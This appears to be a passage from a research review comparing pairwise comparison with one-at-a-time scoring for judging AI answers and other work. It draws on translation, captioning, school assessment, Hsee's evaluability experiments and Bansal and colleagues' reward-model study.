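| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Same words marked when both translations share an error, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
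| Same words marked when both translations share an error, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |

Agreement was highest for both language pairs when translators saw two translations together and marked the errors in each, without choosing between them. Picking the better translation raised agreement by only 0.02 for Chinese–English and by less than 0.01 for English–German, compared with marking errors in one translation at a time. The study therefore gives much stronger support for showing raters two answers together than for asking them to choose one.

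Song and colleagues suggest that picking a winner is hard because the translator has to weigh accuracy and style at once, whereas marking errors breaks the task into definite steps. They also found that agreement in the side-by-side formats was highest for the shortest passages, which fits the idea that comparing long texts overloads people.

The largest change was in how translators treated an error that appeared in both translations. When they saw the translations separately, they often marked it in one and missed it in the other, so a translation could lose just because the translator had noticed the shared error there. This inconsistency also explains why ties were rarer in the one-at-a-time format. Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite with model judges, whose separate scores produced many ties and whose comparisons produced almost none. Two answers can easily get the same overall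 score from 1 to 7, but two separate lists of errors seldom come out equal.

Consistent marking of shared errors doesn't show that comparison helps translators find them. Two translations with the same mistake don't contradict each other, so a translator who overlooks it in one may overlook it in both. Better evidence for the disagreement cue is that translators marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations when they saw them side by side. Part of the increase came from translators relabeling as accuracy errors some problems they had previously assigned to terminology or style. But when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that the translators hadn't marked at all in the one-at-a-time format. They think comparison helps most when only one translation contains the error, as the disagreement argument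 predicts.

English–German showed no such increase. Song and colleagues' explanation is that the two languages are closely related, so translations tend to fail on fluency more than on meaning. Despite the additional errors in Chinese–English, all three formats produced the same winner in each of the five system pairs.

The study's timing weakens these results. The same three translators judged each passage in every format, one at a time in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so they may have improved with practice or remembered some of the texts. Their consistency on shared errors rose even between translations they had never seen side by side, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German. The researchers attribute this to sharper standards learned from comparing, but another year of experience could have had the same effect. The study also had no answer key, so it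 can't show how many of the newly marked errors were real.

### Captions and gestures

Two smaller studies asked for a single overall rating instead of a list of errors, and in both, people agreed more when comparing two items than when rating them one at a time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions described pictures. Each person rated ten captions from 1 to 5, then made ten comparisons between captions of different pictures and ten between captions of the same picture. The researchers converted the ratings into implied preferences and dropped the ties. On average, two people agreed on 85% of these implied preferences, compared with 95% of the direct comparisons across pictures and 90% of those within a picture.

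The 95% agreement is high largely because many of the pairs were easy. Their captions differed by an average of 2.6 points in the source dataset's ratings. Comparisons between captions for the same picture are a fairer test, because their average gap was 1.2 points, close to the gap of about 1.4 between the ten captions that people rated singly. Agreement was still 5 percentage points higher in these comparisons than in the single ratings, but eight people and ten items are too few to show much.

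The majority choice matched the dataset's order in all twenty comparisons. That order comes from averaging other people's single ratings, so the match suggests that comparisons and averaged ratings lead to the same ranking. It gives no reason to think the comparisons were more accurate.

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) used videos of an animated speaker whose gestures came from different AI models. A hundred people chose the more human-like of two videos, with ties allowed, and rated the same videos from 1 to 5. Averaged over twelve people, choices were more reliable (0.77) than ratings (0.62). Individual raters agreed only slightly beyond chance in both formats, at 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings.

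Participants in this study could play only one video at a time, but both videos were on the same page and they had to rate both before moving on, so the ratings weren't truly separate. The relative verdict itself therefore seems to have improved agreement, which it hardly did for the translators. This is probably because the absolute judgments differed. A translator who marks a wrong word can point to something definite, but someone who calls a gesture "moderately" human-like has to decide what the scale means, and according to the argument from Thurstone, that step should add extra noise.

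The videos ranked similarly in both formats, and both showed the large difference in quality between two of the AI models. Wolfert and colleagues add that the winner of a comparison may still be poor.

### Comparative judgment in schools

The largest body of evidence comes from education, where researchers call the method comparative judgement. Assessors compare many pairs of pupils' work, usually answering a broad question such as which piece shows better understanding. The Bradley–Terry model then converts their choices into a score for each piece. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed the original data from 101 such sessions, about three quarters of them in education.

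They measured reliability in two ways. Scale separation reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that is left after subtracting the estimated error:

(variance of scores − average squared error) / variance of scores.

Its median was 0.91. Split-halves reliability is easier to interpret. The researchers randomly divided the assessors into two groups, computed separate scores from each group's choices and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 100 times and took the median. Across the sessions, the typical value was 0.79, with a range of 0.26 to 0.99. This measure underestimates reliability because each group supplies only half of the choices. A standard correction would raise 0.79 to about 0.88.

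These figures are high, but they apply to scores that pool many people's choices. The typical session had 22 assessors, and Kinnear and colleagues recommend at least ten comparisons for each piece of work. A single choice between two AI answers is much less reliable. The meta-analysis also has no control group that scored the same work one piece at a time, so it shows that comparison can be reliable, but not that it is more reliable than scoring.

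Pooling has limits too. In three sessions where members of the public compared coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per sample. This is probably because people like different foods, and collecting more comparisons won't remove that difference.

### Checking comparisons against an outside standard

Nearly all of this evidence so far concerns agreement, and raters who share a weakness for polish would also agree with each other. Some education researchers share this objection. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, complained that the method was spreading to high-stakes tests despite relatively little research on it. They reject the idea that comparisons are valid simply because they pool the views of experts. One of their reasons, according to a reply by Jones and Inglis (2023),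 *The validity of comparative judgement*, is that researchers often remove assessors whose choices differ from the rest, which is hard to reconcile with trusting the assessors' judgment. Removing them also makes the remaining assessors look more unanimous. Jones and Inglis accept that researchers have to test validity in each case, but argue that many have done so.

The most useful of these tests randomly assigned people to the two formats. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon had 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 at three English schools assess 24 answers to a question about fractions, all written by pupils at another school. Half the pupils compared answers and chose the one that showed the better understanding of fractions. The other half saw one answer at a time and moved a slider from 0 ("could not be worse") to 100 ("could not be better"). Neither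 group had marking criteria.

| Correlation of the pupils' combined verdicts with | Pupils who compared | Pupils who scored |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts at the other schools, on average | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Experts' verdicts | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Predicted exam grades of the older pupils who wrote the answers | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| How close the fractions were to the correct order | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The expert benchmarks are not fully independent because each group was checked against experts using its own format: eight experts made comparisons for one group, and one expert used the slider for the other. The exam grades are a better standard because they don't depend on either format, although they cover only 14 of the answers. Against those grades, too, comparison did well and scoring failed completely.

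Scoring with the slider failed so completely that it may not have been a fair test of absolute scoring. The pupils' average ratings didn't agree from one school to the next. Jones and Wheadon say they don't recommend such scoring or regard it as typical, and that they used it to isolate the effect of comparing when there are no criteria. With criteria, absolute scoring can work very well. They cite an earlier study in which seventh-grade pupils marked biology tests against detailed criteria the pupils had helped to write, and the pupils' grades correlated at 0.905 with the teacher's.

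The last row of the table is the most relevant to correctness. The first part of the question asked pupils to put fractions in order of size, and every assessor had a strip of paper showing the correct order. The researchers counted how many steps each answer was from that order. Closer answers tended to do better in the comparisons, but the link was moderate and fell just short of statistical significance. Jones and Wheadon read this as a good sign, since they had asked assessors to judge understanding and didn't want them merely to check the order. But it also means that a set of comparisons can match experts' verdicts and exam grades well while following a checkable fact only loosely. Jones and Davies advise against comparison for work that can be marked objectively, such as spelling tests. An AI model's answers to factual questions can often be marked objectively too, provided that someone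 has the correct answers.

Other checks also support this view, with some reservations. Jones and Inglis report that comparison scores correlated positively, and often highly, with conventional marks in mathematics and science, but only modestly with established tests of the same concepts. They attribute much of the gap to those tests' poor reliability.

They also looked for signs that assessors were rewarding good writing instead of good mathematics. Numeracy predicted the comparison scores of both primary and secondary school pupils, but writing skill predicted only those of primary pupils, so the assessors may have been giving the younger pupils some credit for expression. In another study, experts who had compared exam answers said that errors and untidy presentation had both counted against an answer. Presentation evidently can affect experts' pairwise comparisons, but these findings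 don't show whether the same experts would have been less affected when marking one answer at a time.

The assessors' knowledge made a large difference. When postgraduates who had given up mathematics at 16 compared mathematical work, their choices were unreliable and agreed only modestly with those of mathematicians. Seeing a second answer evidently did not make up for what they didn't know. Experts seem to need the second answer less. In Jones and Wheadon's study, one expert's slider scores correlated at 0.70 with the results of the eight experts' comparisons, although the pupils had had no success with the same slider.

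## The view that it depends on what can be judged in isolation

Jones and Wheadon's expert could presumably score an answer about fractions without a comparison, because experts already know what separates a good one from a poor one. The third view generalises from cases like this. It holds that a quality affects the score of a lone answer only to the extent that the rater can judge that quality without a comparison. One rater may be able to judge the substance this way and another only the polish, so neither format is less swayed by presentation in general.

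The theory behind this view comes from consumer research. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) wanted to explain why people may offer more for product A than for product B when they see both, but more for B when each person sees only one.

### Why some qualities need a comparison

A person can know a value without knowing how good it is. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night but doesn't know what hotels in that country usually charge, and so can't say whether the price is good. In Hsee's terms, the price is hard to evaluate for this traveller, though it would be easy for a local.

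People who see only one option react to a high value on a hard-to-judge attribute much as they would to a low one. That attribute therefore has little effect on how ratings differ between options. The ratings depend mostly on the attributes that are easy to judge, even if everyone would agree that those matter less.

People who see two options can compare them, which makes it easy to judge an attribute that is hard to judge in isolation. Comparison helps little with an attribute that was already easy to judge, so the hard attribute carries more relative weight when people see both options. If one option is better on the hard attribute and the other on the easy one, this shift can reverse the preference, provided that people care enough about the hard attribute and the difference is large enough.

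The argument depends on people knowing whether higher or lower is better, as they do with prices and exam scores. This will matter for factual errors.

Hsee and colleagues tested the claim about options judged alone on 294 students, who each rated one university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. The applicant had taken an unfamiliar exam. Some students knew nothing about its usual scores, some knew the average (1,250), and some knew the worst and best (1,100 and 1,400).

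| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no information rated the highest score only 0.7 points above the lowest. Those who knew the average distinguished scores above it from scores below it, but did not reliably distinguish two scores on the same side. When students knew the range, they rated the highest score 5.3 points above the lowest. Similarly, when Lin removed the official answer, his model judges gave stronger and weaker answers scores that were closer together.

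### Dictionaries, ice cream and dinnerware

In Hsee's first experiment, 116 students imagined they were looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one. All of them said how much they would pay, so the groups differed only in what they saw.

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one (t = 7.11, a far bigger difference than chance would produce). Among students who saw only one, those shown the undamaged dictionary offered more, although this difference was not statistically significant (t = 1.69, p = 0.1). The reversal between the two conditions was clear (t = 4.56). Few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but anyone can recognise a torn cover as a defect.

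Each dictionary had an advantage, so neither preference was plainly a mistake. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) removed this ambiguity by using pairs in which one option was simply worth more. In one experiment, 69 students saw drawings of either 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup or 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. In another, 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces, and the larger set had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones.

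| Option | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ounces of ice cream, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 ounces of ice cream, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

Students who saw only one of the servings offered 36% more for the smaller one. They couldn't easily judge whether 8 ounces was generous, but they could see how full the cup was. A polished answer with little in it is like the small, overfilled cup, because its appearance is easier to judge than its contents. Hsee adds that people in the ice cream business might not have made this mistake, because they know what a given amount is worth.

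Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated both experiments. A conference talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives the effect sizes in standard deviations. People who saw one option at a time again preferred the smaller one, by 0.32 for ice cream and 0.76 for dinnerware (originally 0.74 and 0.97). People who saw both preferred the larger one much less strongly than before, by 0.33 and 0.09 (originally 0.92 and 0.37).

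The talk's abstract suggests that Hsee's mechanism may therefore be wrong, since the larger amount should have been obvious in a comparison. Seeing both dinnerware sets still almost eliminated a strong preference for the smaller one, but the replication does not show that it led people to prefer the larger one.

### Switching the reversal off

If the reversal occurs because one attribute is hard to judge alone, making that attribute easier to judge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students, using two CD changers (players that hold several discs). One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Hsee also told some students that most models on the market have between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion.

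| Information and viewing | Clearer sound, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| No range, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |

Telling students the usual range in a single sentence had the same effect on their preference as showing them the second product. In another experiment, 98 students priced televisions described by two unexplained index numbers, one for picture clarity and one for the warranty. No reversal occurred until the students learned that the warranty number meant months. The reversal therefore required one attribute that was easy to judge in isolation and one that was hard.

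Because of these experiments, the hypothesis does more than describe results that researchers already had. The experiments also suggest that a rater could score AI answers one at a time without the usual disadvantage, if the rater knew enough about how good or bad answers to that question usually are.

### Averaging one answer, adding up two

A long AI answer often contains the same core as a short one plus some mildly useful background. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports that people tend to judge such combinations by roughly averaging the parts, so adding something decent to something excellent makes the whole less impressive. In seven studies, the people who put the packages together did not foresee this.

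Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found across four studies that people averaged when they saw one package and added when they saw two side by side. In the first study, law professors judged candidates for a law faculty. Listing middle-tier publications beside a higher-tier one lowered the professors' opinion of a candidate they judged alone, but raised it when they judged the same candidate next to another. Law professors know how good a middle-tier publication is, so ignorance of the attribute, which drives the effect in Hsee's experiments, can't be the whole explanation here. Expertise may therefore protect raters less than the ice cream example suggests. Weaver and Garcia traced the change to a shift in people's reference points.

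Averaging and adding can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. Suppose the short answer makes one excellent point worth 9, and the long answer adds three decent points worth 5 each. The long answer's average is 6, which is below 9, but its sum is 24. A real impression won't follow this arithmetic exactly. Weaver and Garcia found that each mildly favourable item lowered evaluations made in isolation by about the same amount, whereas a strict average would fall by less each time.

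The finding implies that mildly useful extra material could lower an AI answer's score when it is rated alone but still help it win a comparison. This is an inference from research on CVs and other bundles of information, and nobody appears to have tested it directly on AI answers. If it holds, the two formats would disagree about length even among careful raters. The comparison might also give the more accurate result, since accurate and useful background may really make an answer better. Padding with no value should add nothing, unless raters mistake it for something useful.

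*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict things like a student's grades. Irrelevant details about the student made the predictions less extreme. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the details had been picked at random. People apparently assume that whatever someone tells them is relevant, and raters may assume the same about a chatbot's extra paragraphs.

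In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people gave longer AI answers higher ratings, by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of length. This result seems to conflict with the inference, but it can't show whether length would help an answer that someone saw alone. In the later turns of each conversation, people rated two answers from the same model, so at least some of the scores came from people who had more than one answer to consider.

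### When comparison weakened a stereotype

Comparison can also draw attention away from an irrelevant cue. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a 2012 working paper published in *Management Science* in 2016, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman had 554 people act as employers. The job was either adding up numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Women and men performed about equally well at both, but the first task fits a stereotype about men and the second a stereotype about women.

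Employers saw a candidate's sex and first-round score, which was 9 or 10, and knew that the average was 10. They could hire a candidate they saw or take a random person from the pool. They earned a dollar for every correct answer the person they chose had given in a second round, so relying on a stereotype could cost them money.

In the arithmetic task, 65% of the employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 hired him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw these two candidates together, 57% chose the woman and 3% the man. Across both tasks, 51% hired a below-average candidate they saw alone, compared with about 8% of those who saw two candidates. Some of that drop comes from the additional option, because random choices would have given 50% with one candidate and 33% with two, but 8% is far below 33%.

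Hsee's theory doesn't fully account for this result. The employers who saw one candidate knew the average score, so they could tell that a 10 was average and a 9 was below it. Yet the score made little difference to their choices in the arithmetic task, though it did matter in the word task. Bohnet and colleagues offer two other explanations. Comparison may make people think more deliberately, or the second candidate's score may give them more evidence against the stereotype. In a statistical model that included both effects of seeing candidates side by side, the increased weight of performance remained significant, but the reduced weight of the stereotype did not.

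Confident tone is like gender in this experiment if it is unrelated to whether an answer is correct. But correctness is harder to judge than the candidates' scores were. The employers saw each score as a number, whereas a rater of AI answers has to work out which one is correct.

### Neither kind of viewing is reliable in general

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, thinks it far too simple to conclude from Bohnet's experiment that joint viewing is better, even though it provides more information. People who see one option may neglect important characteristics because they can't assess them, while people who see two may give too much weight to whatever differs between the options, even if it hardly affects anyone's experience. Sellers can exploit either weakness.

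Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post on Sunstein's argument, questions whether the dictionary with 20,000 entries is really better than the one with 10,000. The larger book is heavier and slower to search, and most buyers may never need the additional words. Similarly, a seller could advertise a screen with 1.073 billion colours against a rival's 16.7 million, although the buyer may see no difference. Someone who sees a chatbot answer with twelve tips beside one with six could make the same mistake of assuming that more is better.

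According to *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004), people who compare outcomes overestimate how much the difference between them will matter later. Some experiments suggest that this mistake is most likely when the outcomes differ in quantity. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, with mixed results overall. In the first, people who compared selling 80 books with selling 160 expected too large a difference in happiness, as in the original study, but they didn't overestimate differences of kind.

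The better kind of viewing therefore depends on the goal, as Hsee argued in 1998. He favours joint viewing when a verdict should match objective quality, because it reveals differences that people otherwise miss. Separate viewing may be better for predicting someone's later experience, since people mostly use a product without its rival beside it. Chatbot users also usually read one answer at a time, so separate scores might predict their satisfaction better, even if comparisons tracked correctness better. Sunstein's objection applies even when correctness is the goal, because a comparison may make some other difference, such as length, more noticeable than the error.

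### Predictions for four features of an answer

The following table applies the theory to a rater who has no special knowledge of the question.

| Feature | When the rater sees one answer | When the rater sees two |
|---|---|---|
| Length from mildly useful material | Little effect, or a lower score | The longer answer gains |
| Confident tone | Raises the score | Still helps, but loses relative weight if a difference in substance becomes apparent |
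| Visible error | Lowers the score, perhaps too much | Still counts, but the rater weighs it against other differences |
| Error that needs outside knowledge | Goes unnoticed | May become a visible disagreement, without showing which answer is right |

Length should gain weight in comparisons because raters can easily see which of two answers is longer, even when they can't easily say how much detail the question deserves. The format should matter less to raters who have scored hundreds of answers, since they know the usual range. The speech judges that Huo and colleagues tested fit the main prediction, preferring fuller sentences in comparisons but not consistently in separate scores. However, these judges were models, unlike Hsee's participants, who were students.

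Tone is different because people can judge it in isolation, having heard confident and hesitant speakers all their lives. Hsee and colleagues point to studies in which students rated slick lecturers with little substance above duller lecturers who covered the material in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh suggested in 1984 that students can judge expressiveness in isolation but have no clear standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that comparing lectures would make their ratings reflect the content more accurately. If the same holds for AI answers, scoring them one at a time would offer little protection against a confident tone.

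Tripathi and colleagues' results with model judges contradict that prediction. An attribute that is easy to judge alone should have about the same influence in both formats, yet the rewrites changed far more pairwise verdicts than verdicts based on separate scores. Perhaps the seven-point scale was too coarse to capture differences in tone, or these models can't judge tone in isolation as people can. Unless one of these explanations is right, the theory is wrong about how tone affects model judges.

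An obvious slip, such as leaving out a paragraph the user asked for, is like the torn cover. Raters should notice it in either format, and the large judges in Tripathi's instruction test usually did, at least before the researchers made the faulty answers sound assertive. In separate scoring, a small but obvious slip may outweigh a lot of good content, as the broken saucers did. Two flawed answers may also look better together than apart. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and Leclerc in which products that fell short of a natural reference point seemed more attractive side by side. If raters take an error-free answer as that reference point, comparing two faulty answers would make both seem more acceptable.

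The theory's main assumption does not cover factual errors that require outside knowledge to detect. A buyer comparing two distortion figures knows that lower is better, but a rater who sees two conflicting dates has no such rule for choosing between them. The rater needs a trustworthy source, which a second answer may not provide.

Model judges also need relevant background knowledge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that marked suspected errors in answers. The judge wrongly flagged 15% of correct answers when it had that knowledge, 20% when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it saw the question and answer without the knowledge. The study attributes the last result to the judge forming its own belief about the right answer after seeing the question, then using that belief as the standard. A judge that sees only one answer can therefore still compare it with its own,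 and this can make its verdict less accurate.

### Findings that would count against the view

Before seeing the results, researchers testing the theory need to measure how well raters can judge each feature alone. Otherwise, they could call any feature "hard to evaluate" once it turned out to matter more in comparisons, and no result could contradict the theory. Hsee asked participants to rate, from 1 to 4, whether they had any idea how good a value was. In his experiment with programmers, the average rating was 3.7 for the candidates' grades and 2.1 for the number of programs the candidates had written.

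A study of AI answers could ask the same question about length, tone and accuracy, then vary each feature separately. It could show raters one answer or two, and give half of them reference material such as a verified answer and examples of typical responses. It would count against the theory if comparison added no more weight to features that raters found hard to judge alone than to easy ones, or if reference material made the features easier to judge but left the difference between the formats unchanged. To test the averaging claim, researchers could add accurate, mildly useful paragraphs one at a time to an excellent short answer. If raters who see only one version give higher scores to the longer ones, that claim is wrong for AI answers.

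## Whether the two formats give the same verdict on the same answers

A developer's choice between comparison and absolute scoring matters because the two can pick different winners. In an early direct test on AI answers, Bansal and colleagues collected both 1-to-7 scores and pairwise choices for pairs of answers that one small language model, Alpaca-7B, had written to the same prompt. People judged 500 pairs and GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000. For both people and GPT-3.5, the preferences implied by the scores differed from the direct choices in about 60% of pairs.

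Ties make up most of that 60%. The first three rows below are sums of the percentages that Bansal and colleagues published, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Same winner, where both formats named one | 66% | 62% |
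| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Outright reversals are therefore much rarer than the headline suggests. The study's design also partly explains the mismatched ties. About four fifths of the scores were above 4, and people often gave a perfect 7, which left many pairs with equal scores. In the comparisons, people could choose a tie but were told to do so sparingly. GPT-3.5 was instructed to pick one of the two answers, with no option for a tie. The researchers recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers, which happened in 47% of pairs.

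### Agreement beyond chance

Two formats that had nothing in common would still agree sometimes. To find out how often, one multiplies the share of each verdict in one format by its share in the other and adds up the results. For the human raters (ties, then wins for the first and second answer), that gives

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33.

Cohen's kappa expresses the actual agreement as a share of the possible improvement on chance:

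(0.406 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.11.

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.11 is very low. But changing the format altered the verdict roughly as often as changing the rater did. In the comparisons, the fourth rater agreed with the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. By the same rule, the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0). Chance alone would give about 55% in either case, if the fourth rater called ties about as often as the majority did.

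The match isn't exact. Each format's verdict pooled three people, while the 62.7% sets three people against one, and a single person's verdict is noisier. If the formats measured the same thing, they should have agreed somewhat more than 63%. That leaves room for a real effect of format, but the experiment can't isolate it, because thirteen people did the scoring and thirteen others did the comparing. (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* describes the two sets of labels as coming from the same annotators, which is a mistake.)

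In a third procedure, described in the paper's appendix, Bansal and colleagues collected 1-to-7 scores for both answers while both were in view. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by the separate scores in 58% of pairs, almost as often as the direct choices did. Either viewing the answers together accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, or most of it is noise that would also appear if people scored the same answers separately a second time. Repeating the separate scoring would have settled this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

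Other studies suggest that the noise is large. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked crowdworkers to repeat their ratings after a week. The same person's score for the same summary changed by an average of 0.92 points on a five-point scale. Comparisons are noisy too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave each pair of answers to two graduate students in opposite orders. Their verdicts differed for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when a single model had written all the answers, as in Bansal's pairs.

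Reversals also tend to involve small differences in score. When the two formats produced opposite winners, the human scores differed by 1.28 points on average, against 1.58 when they produced the same one. If the researchers rounded average scores to whole numbers here, as they did elsewhere, at least 72% of the reversals involved answers only one point apart. In one example from the appendix, three raters gave one answer 5, 6 and 7, and three others gave its rival 6, 7 and 7. The rival won by 7 to 6 after rounding, but lost the side-by-side comparison by two votes to one.

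### Dense answers and accurate ones

Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that people scoring answers one at a time rated denser answers higher, while people comparing answers preferred accuracy. That would support the view that comparison directs attention to substance.

An example in their appendix shows the reverse. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using each of two characters' names only once. One answer was short and had no blank. The other was a story of about 60 words in which two people share an orange. It repeated the names throughout and gave away the solution. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the story, one because the shorter answer was "kind of boring in comparison". The people who scored the answers separately gave the story a 2 and the shorter answer a 4, and listed the rules the story had broken. The researchers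 attribute the story's win in the comparison to its density.

In a second example, the model was asked to explain what the video game series *Age of Empires* is. One answer was a summary, and the other copied the source text until it hit the length limit. All three people who compared the answers preferred the copy for its detail. Scored alone, the copy got a 4 and the summary a 5, and one rater objected that the copy "simply copies the input". In both examples, raters who saw one answer judged it against the task, as the first view predicts, while those who saw two preferred the richer text.

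Two examples can't establish that pattern, and the abstract doesn't establish its opposite. Bansal and colleagues collected explanations for 50 prompts, but they print only six cases and don't count how often either tendency occurred. The formats did agree on a question about Manchester United's record goalscorer, where one answer was plainly wrong. All three people comparing the answers chose Wayne Rooney over an invented "Sir Ralph Chapman", and at least one of them had checked on Google. The separate scores were 7 and 1.

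The study found no effect of length in either format. In the human comparisons, winners and losers both averaged 49.5 words. Answers that people scored 2 averaged 45 words and those they scored 7 averaged 48, with no steady rise in between. But Alpaca's answers were limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so raters never saw the long, elaborate answers that cause concern today. The limit also cut some answers off in mid-sentence, which may have made the longer ones less appealing. And an average over all pairs doesn't hold correctness fixed. Bansal and colleagues note that their result doesn't show that people are indifferent to length in general.

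### Each format favours its own choices

If noise were the whole explanation, it should mostly average out over tens of thousands of labels. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. People used both formats to judge the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

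When people compared answers side by side, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, answers picked by the score-trained model won 39.2%, and answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people scored answers one at a time, the score-trained model's picks came out ahead, improving on a random answer by 5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model's picks.

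People favoured the comparison-trained model when they compared answers side by side, but showed no clear preference when they scored answers one at a time. The 0.7-point difference under scoring is too small to indicate a preference, because with 553 prompts the sampling error on each win rate is about 4 points either way. Scoring answers separately also produces more ties, and since a tie counts as half a win, ties pull every win rate towards 50% and shrink the differences.

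The evidence is more even when GPT-3.5 is the evaluator. With a different kind of reward model, its scores favoured the score-trained picks by 47.7% to 42.0%, and its comparisons favoured the comparison-trained picks by 47.3% to 43.9%. The pattern held when the researchers turned the scores into pairs before training, so the training method doesn't explain it. But GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels, so the results may only reflect its own habits in each format. That objection is weaker for the human comparisons, because those raters had no part in the labels. GPT-3.5 and the human raters therefore favoured some of the same qualities when they compared answers. The study has no answer key, so it can't show whether those qualities were accuracy or polish.

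### Where comparison makes people agree more

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) tested both formats on machine-written text in three pairs of experiments. In one experiment of each pair, people scored texts one at a time on a scale. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further if their preference was stronger. The texts were weather forecasts for oil rigs, descriptions that had to pick out one piece of furniture or one face from several, and Wikipedia introductions in which software had chosen how to refer to people.

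The table gives Kendall's W, which measures how similarly the raters ranked the competing systems, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| | Clarity, scored | Clarity, compared | Fluency, scored | Fluency, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Furniture and faces | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

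Comparison raised agreement about clarity in all three experiments and made almost no difference to agreement about fluency. Belz and Kow suspect that clarity, which here meant whether a reader could tell who or what the text referred to, was harder to judge on a scale. Hsee's theory would predict this, since a reader can tell whether a sentence runs smoothly without seeing another one. Fluency is closer to presentation than clarity is. On this evidence, comparison makes people agree more about substance but not about style, though greater agreement doesn't mean their judgments are more accurate.

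Belz and Kow also found more statistically significant differences between systems with comparisons than with scores in five of the six cases. Two of their three comparison experiments collected far more judgments than the matching scoring experiments, which makes such differences easier to detect. In the Wikipedia experiment, where the numbers of judgments were equal, comparisons yielded more significant differences in clarity (26 against 19 of a possible 45) and slightly fewer in fluency (24 against 27).

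Later work on summaries found other exceptions. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had people either score summaries from 1 to 7 or rank five of them. Ranking raised agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.22 to 0.43 for coherence, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.18 for repetition. Most of the summaries repeated nothing, so people scoring them could give a 7 each time, while people ranking them had to invent an order.

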